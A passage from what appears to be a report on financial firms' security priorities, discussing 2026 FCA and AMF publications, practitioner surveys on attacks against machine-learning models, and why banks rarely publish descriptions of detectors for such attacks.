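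Supervisors gave security teams a lot of other work in 2026. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that in September the FCA published observations on how frontier AI may affect firms' resilience to cyberattacks. Most of these observations concern finding and repairing software flaws. The FCA suggests that firms consider where repairs will be delayed, whether they can test and install fixes quickly enough, and how their suppliers are preparing for more patches. A security team that spends the autumn on this work has less time to study the inputs to a credit model.

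But this can't explain the French result, which the AMF published in February 2026 from answers firms gave before most of the year's warnings. Also, no published figures show that firms moved money away from protecting their models. Some of the new work could even help, because the FCA's observations mention limits on what AI models may do and human approval for riskier actions.

A broader and more convincing explanation is that organisations already gave ordinary attacks priority over attacks on AI before the warnings of 2026, which probably reinforced that priority. In 2020, organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that their emphasis was still on traditional security. Two years later, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners an open question about their most pressing AI security problems. They counted 35 mentions of conventional security problems, such as access control, and 21 of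 attacks that exploit machine learning.

### Firms that do notice attacks

A few firms seem to notice attacks on AI, but none appears to have published a description of a working detector with its cost and results. Karaosman and colleagues surveyed 14 practitioners, eight of them in finance. In their results, five had directly encountered threats such as evasion or data poisoning, although the figure in the abstract corresponds to four. Four had encountered misuse of customer-facing AI systems. Karaosman and colleagues don't explain how these practitioners noticed the problems or whether they worked in finance.

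One of the French market infrastructures told the AMF that it uses an AI model to detect market abuse by comparing its own data with outside sources. The model raises alerts and writes an explanation of each one, and experts check the alerts before anyone acts. Of the financial systems described in any detail, this is the closest to one that detects attacks on AI, but it looks for market manipulation instead. The AMF does not say how much it costs.

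Among sector bodies, FS-ISAC has published lists of threats to AI, but apparently no account of a detector that its members share.

Firms have good reason to keep quiet about how they detect attacks, since a published description would help attackers avoid detection. Karaosman and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements, and operational restrictions still limited what some participants could tell them. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that no bank has built such a detector. But a bank considering one has no published costs or results from another bank to show its budget committee.
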